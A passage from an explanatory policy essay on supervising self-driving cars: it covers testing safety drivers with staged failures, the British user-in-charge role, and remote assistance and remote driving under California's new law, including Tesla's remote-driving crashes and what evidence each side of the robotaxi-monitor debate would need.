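A rule could let inspectors check this. For example, it might allow a company to test on public roads only if its safety drivers, as a group, stop at least 80 per cent of staged failures. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, the company could stage 200 failures on a closed track, spread across its drivers, and pass if they missed no more than 30. A company whose drivers had a true miss rate of 10 per cent would almost always pass. If the drivers did as badly as those in the experiment by Victor and colleagues, they would miss about 56, and the company would almost certainly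 fail.

For the test to be meaningful, the inspector should pick the day and hour, preferably near the end of a shift, and most laps should contain no failure. Otherwise drivers would be fresh and expecting a failure. The inspector should also choose the failures, or the company could train its drivers to recognise a standard set. The 80 per cent limit is only an example, and a car that fails more often needs a stricter one.

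The rule could also give the inspector access to the cabin video. If drivers used their phones in 5 per cent of working hours, checking 60 hours chosen at random would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one case. This would take one person about a week and a half, or less at double speed. A real-time camera would still be needed to catch lapses as they happen.

The main objection is that drivers may pass on a track and still miss failures on the street after months in which nothing has gone wrong. The test would be more informative than a licence check, but it would show how well drivers can perform at their best and only hint at how they usually perform. It would also cost small companies proportionately more. Koopman would presumably reply that a company unable to afford attentive drivers shouldn't be testing on public roads, and it's hard to disagree when the car is unproven.

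### The British user-in-charge

British law instead lets the person in the seat stop watching the road while the car drives itself. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, proposed a new legal role, the user-in-charge, in *Automated Vehicles* (2022). A user-in-charge must be in the car, in a position to operate the controls, and qualified and fit to drive, but does not have to monitor the road while the car drives itself. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adopted the idea. Under the Act, a car counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone on board watching it in order to intervene.

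While the system is on, the user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives. She remains responsible for other things, such as insurance and making sure children wear seat belts. If the car issues a transition demand, she must take over, and she becomes legally responsible for the driving again when the time allowed runs out. The commissions wanted the demand to be clear, to engage more than one sense, and to leave her enough time to gain situation awareness. UN Regulation 157 allows at least ten seconds.

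Countries disagree about what this person should do when something goes wrong and the car issues no demand. SAE expects a Level 3 user to respond to some failures, such as a burst tyre, without being prompted. German law refers to "obvious circumstances" that call for her to take over. The commissions concluded that she should have no duty to respond without a transition demand. This seems right, because someone who must respond to obvious events has to keep looking up to check for them. The commissions also made a recommendation on preventing dangerous interventions by the user-in-charge, who may suddenly look up from a film and grab the wheel for no good reason.

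Her immunity from blame does not protect her if the car fails without warning, so the approach, like UN Regulation 157, is safe only for a car that could be trusted with nobody watching. The Act requires self-driving cars to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and a prototype would not qualify. A safety driver in a British road test is still legally the driver, and has the same duty to watch and can be prosecuted just as before.

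### Moving the person to a control room

For cars with no user-in-charge, the commissions recommended that a licensed operator oversee each journey. They distinguished remote assistance, in which a person advises the car, from remote driving, in which a person steers and brakes it. Waymo's remote staff provide assistance, while Tesla's sometimes drive the car remotely.

California will regulate both more closely under Senate Bill 1246, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. Most of the law takes effect on 1 July 2028, according to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). The law sets rules on where remote drivers are located and how they are licensed, and requires "local incident technicians" who can go to a car in trouble. Companies must also notify local governments during systemwide failures. The state can fine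 companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes, as Moon (2026) reported in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*.

A remote team costs far less than a monitor in every car. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 needs two minutes of help every five hours. On average, fewer than seven people would be busy, so a staff of 15 would usually answer quickly. If a power cut stopped 300 cars at once, those 15 people would need 40 minutes to help them all. A power cut in San Francisco caused a similar problem in December 2025, when Waymo's cars blocked streets. Local technicians help with cars that nobody can free remotely, but they may also get stuck in the traffic.

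Remote driving also adds a delay. If the video takes 0.2 seconds to reach the driver and her command takes 0.1 seconds to return, a car at 25 mph travels more than 3 metres beyond where she saw it before it responds. At 65 mph the distance is almost 9 metres. She can allow for a steady delay by driving slowly, but not for one that varies or for a connection that drops. She also can't feel the car move, and because she hasn't seen what happened before she connected, she needs time to work out where the surrounding traffic is, as in any takeover.

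These problems are manageable when the car has already stopped, but they mean remote staff can't prevent a crash that is two seconds away. The car also won't request help with a hazard it hasn't detected. A remote employee could watch one car continuously, but she would then face the same boredom as a safety driver, as well as the delay.

Remote driving has led to crashes even at low speed. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two Tesla crashes in Austin. Both cars had a safety monitor on board to catch the software's errors, but remote drivers made the errors in both crashes. In July 2025, the monitor asked for help, and the remote driver sped up, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026, another remote driver hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph.

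Motorhead counts five such crashes. In four of them, the car had already stopped or couldn't continue when the remote driver took over. The newsletter contrasts these with more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, none of which describes anyone driving remotely at the time of a crash. Those companies' remote staff don't drive the cars, so the contrast doesn't show that they are better at it. Loynds notes that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but crash reports leave out takeovers that went well. Without the total number of takeovers, nobody can say how risky remote driving is.

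### What each side would have to show

| Position | What its supporters would have to show |
|---|---|
| A person in every robotaxi | Monitors prevent clearly more crashes than they cause in the cars that would use them, and other measures wouldn't do it more cheaply |
| Nobody on board | The car's record holds up on the new city's roads and in its weather, including for serious injuries |
| A person with managed attention | The measures reduce missed failures as well as looks away from the road |
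| Remote staff | Cars stop safely without help, and a mass failure doesn't leave them blocking streets for long |

Supporters of the Minneapolis ordinance could also argue for it on employment grounds alone. They would then have to show, with more than crash statistics, that paying people to sit in robotaxis helps rideshare drivers more than spending the same money on other support for them, such as retraining.

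The most direct test of the safety claim would randomly assign monitors to cars with the same software in the same area, removing the confounding in Tesla's record. If driverless cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, as Waymo's did, the test would need about 170 million miles in each group to detect a 25 per cent reduction, more than three times the driverless mileage in the study by Teoh and colleagues. Counting every reported contact would cut that to roughly 40 million miles, although many of the extra contacts would be minor scrapes.

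A regulator could get a partial answer sooner by requiring companies to publish their supervised mileage and what their simulations show would have happened if the human had not taken over in each case. Waymo released such an analysis for its Phoenix cars in 2020, so the method already exists. A city that wants monitors for the first winter could make publishing this data a condition of the permit, and decide in advance that the monitor requirement would end if monitors prevented fewer than a set number of crashes.
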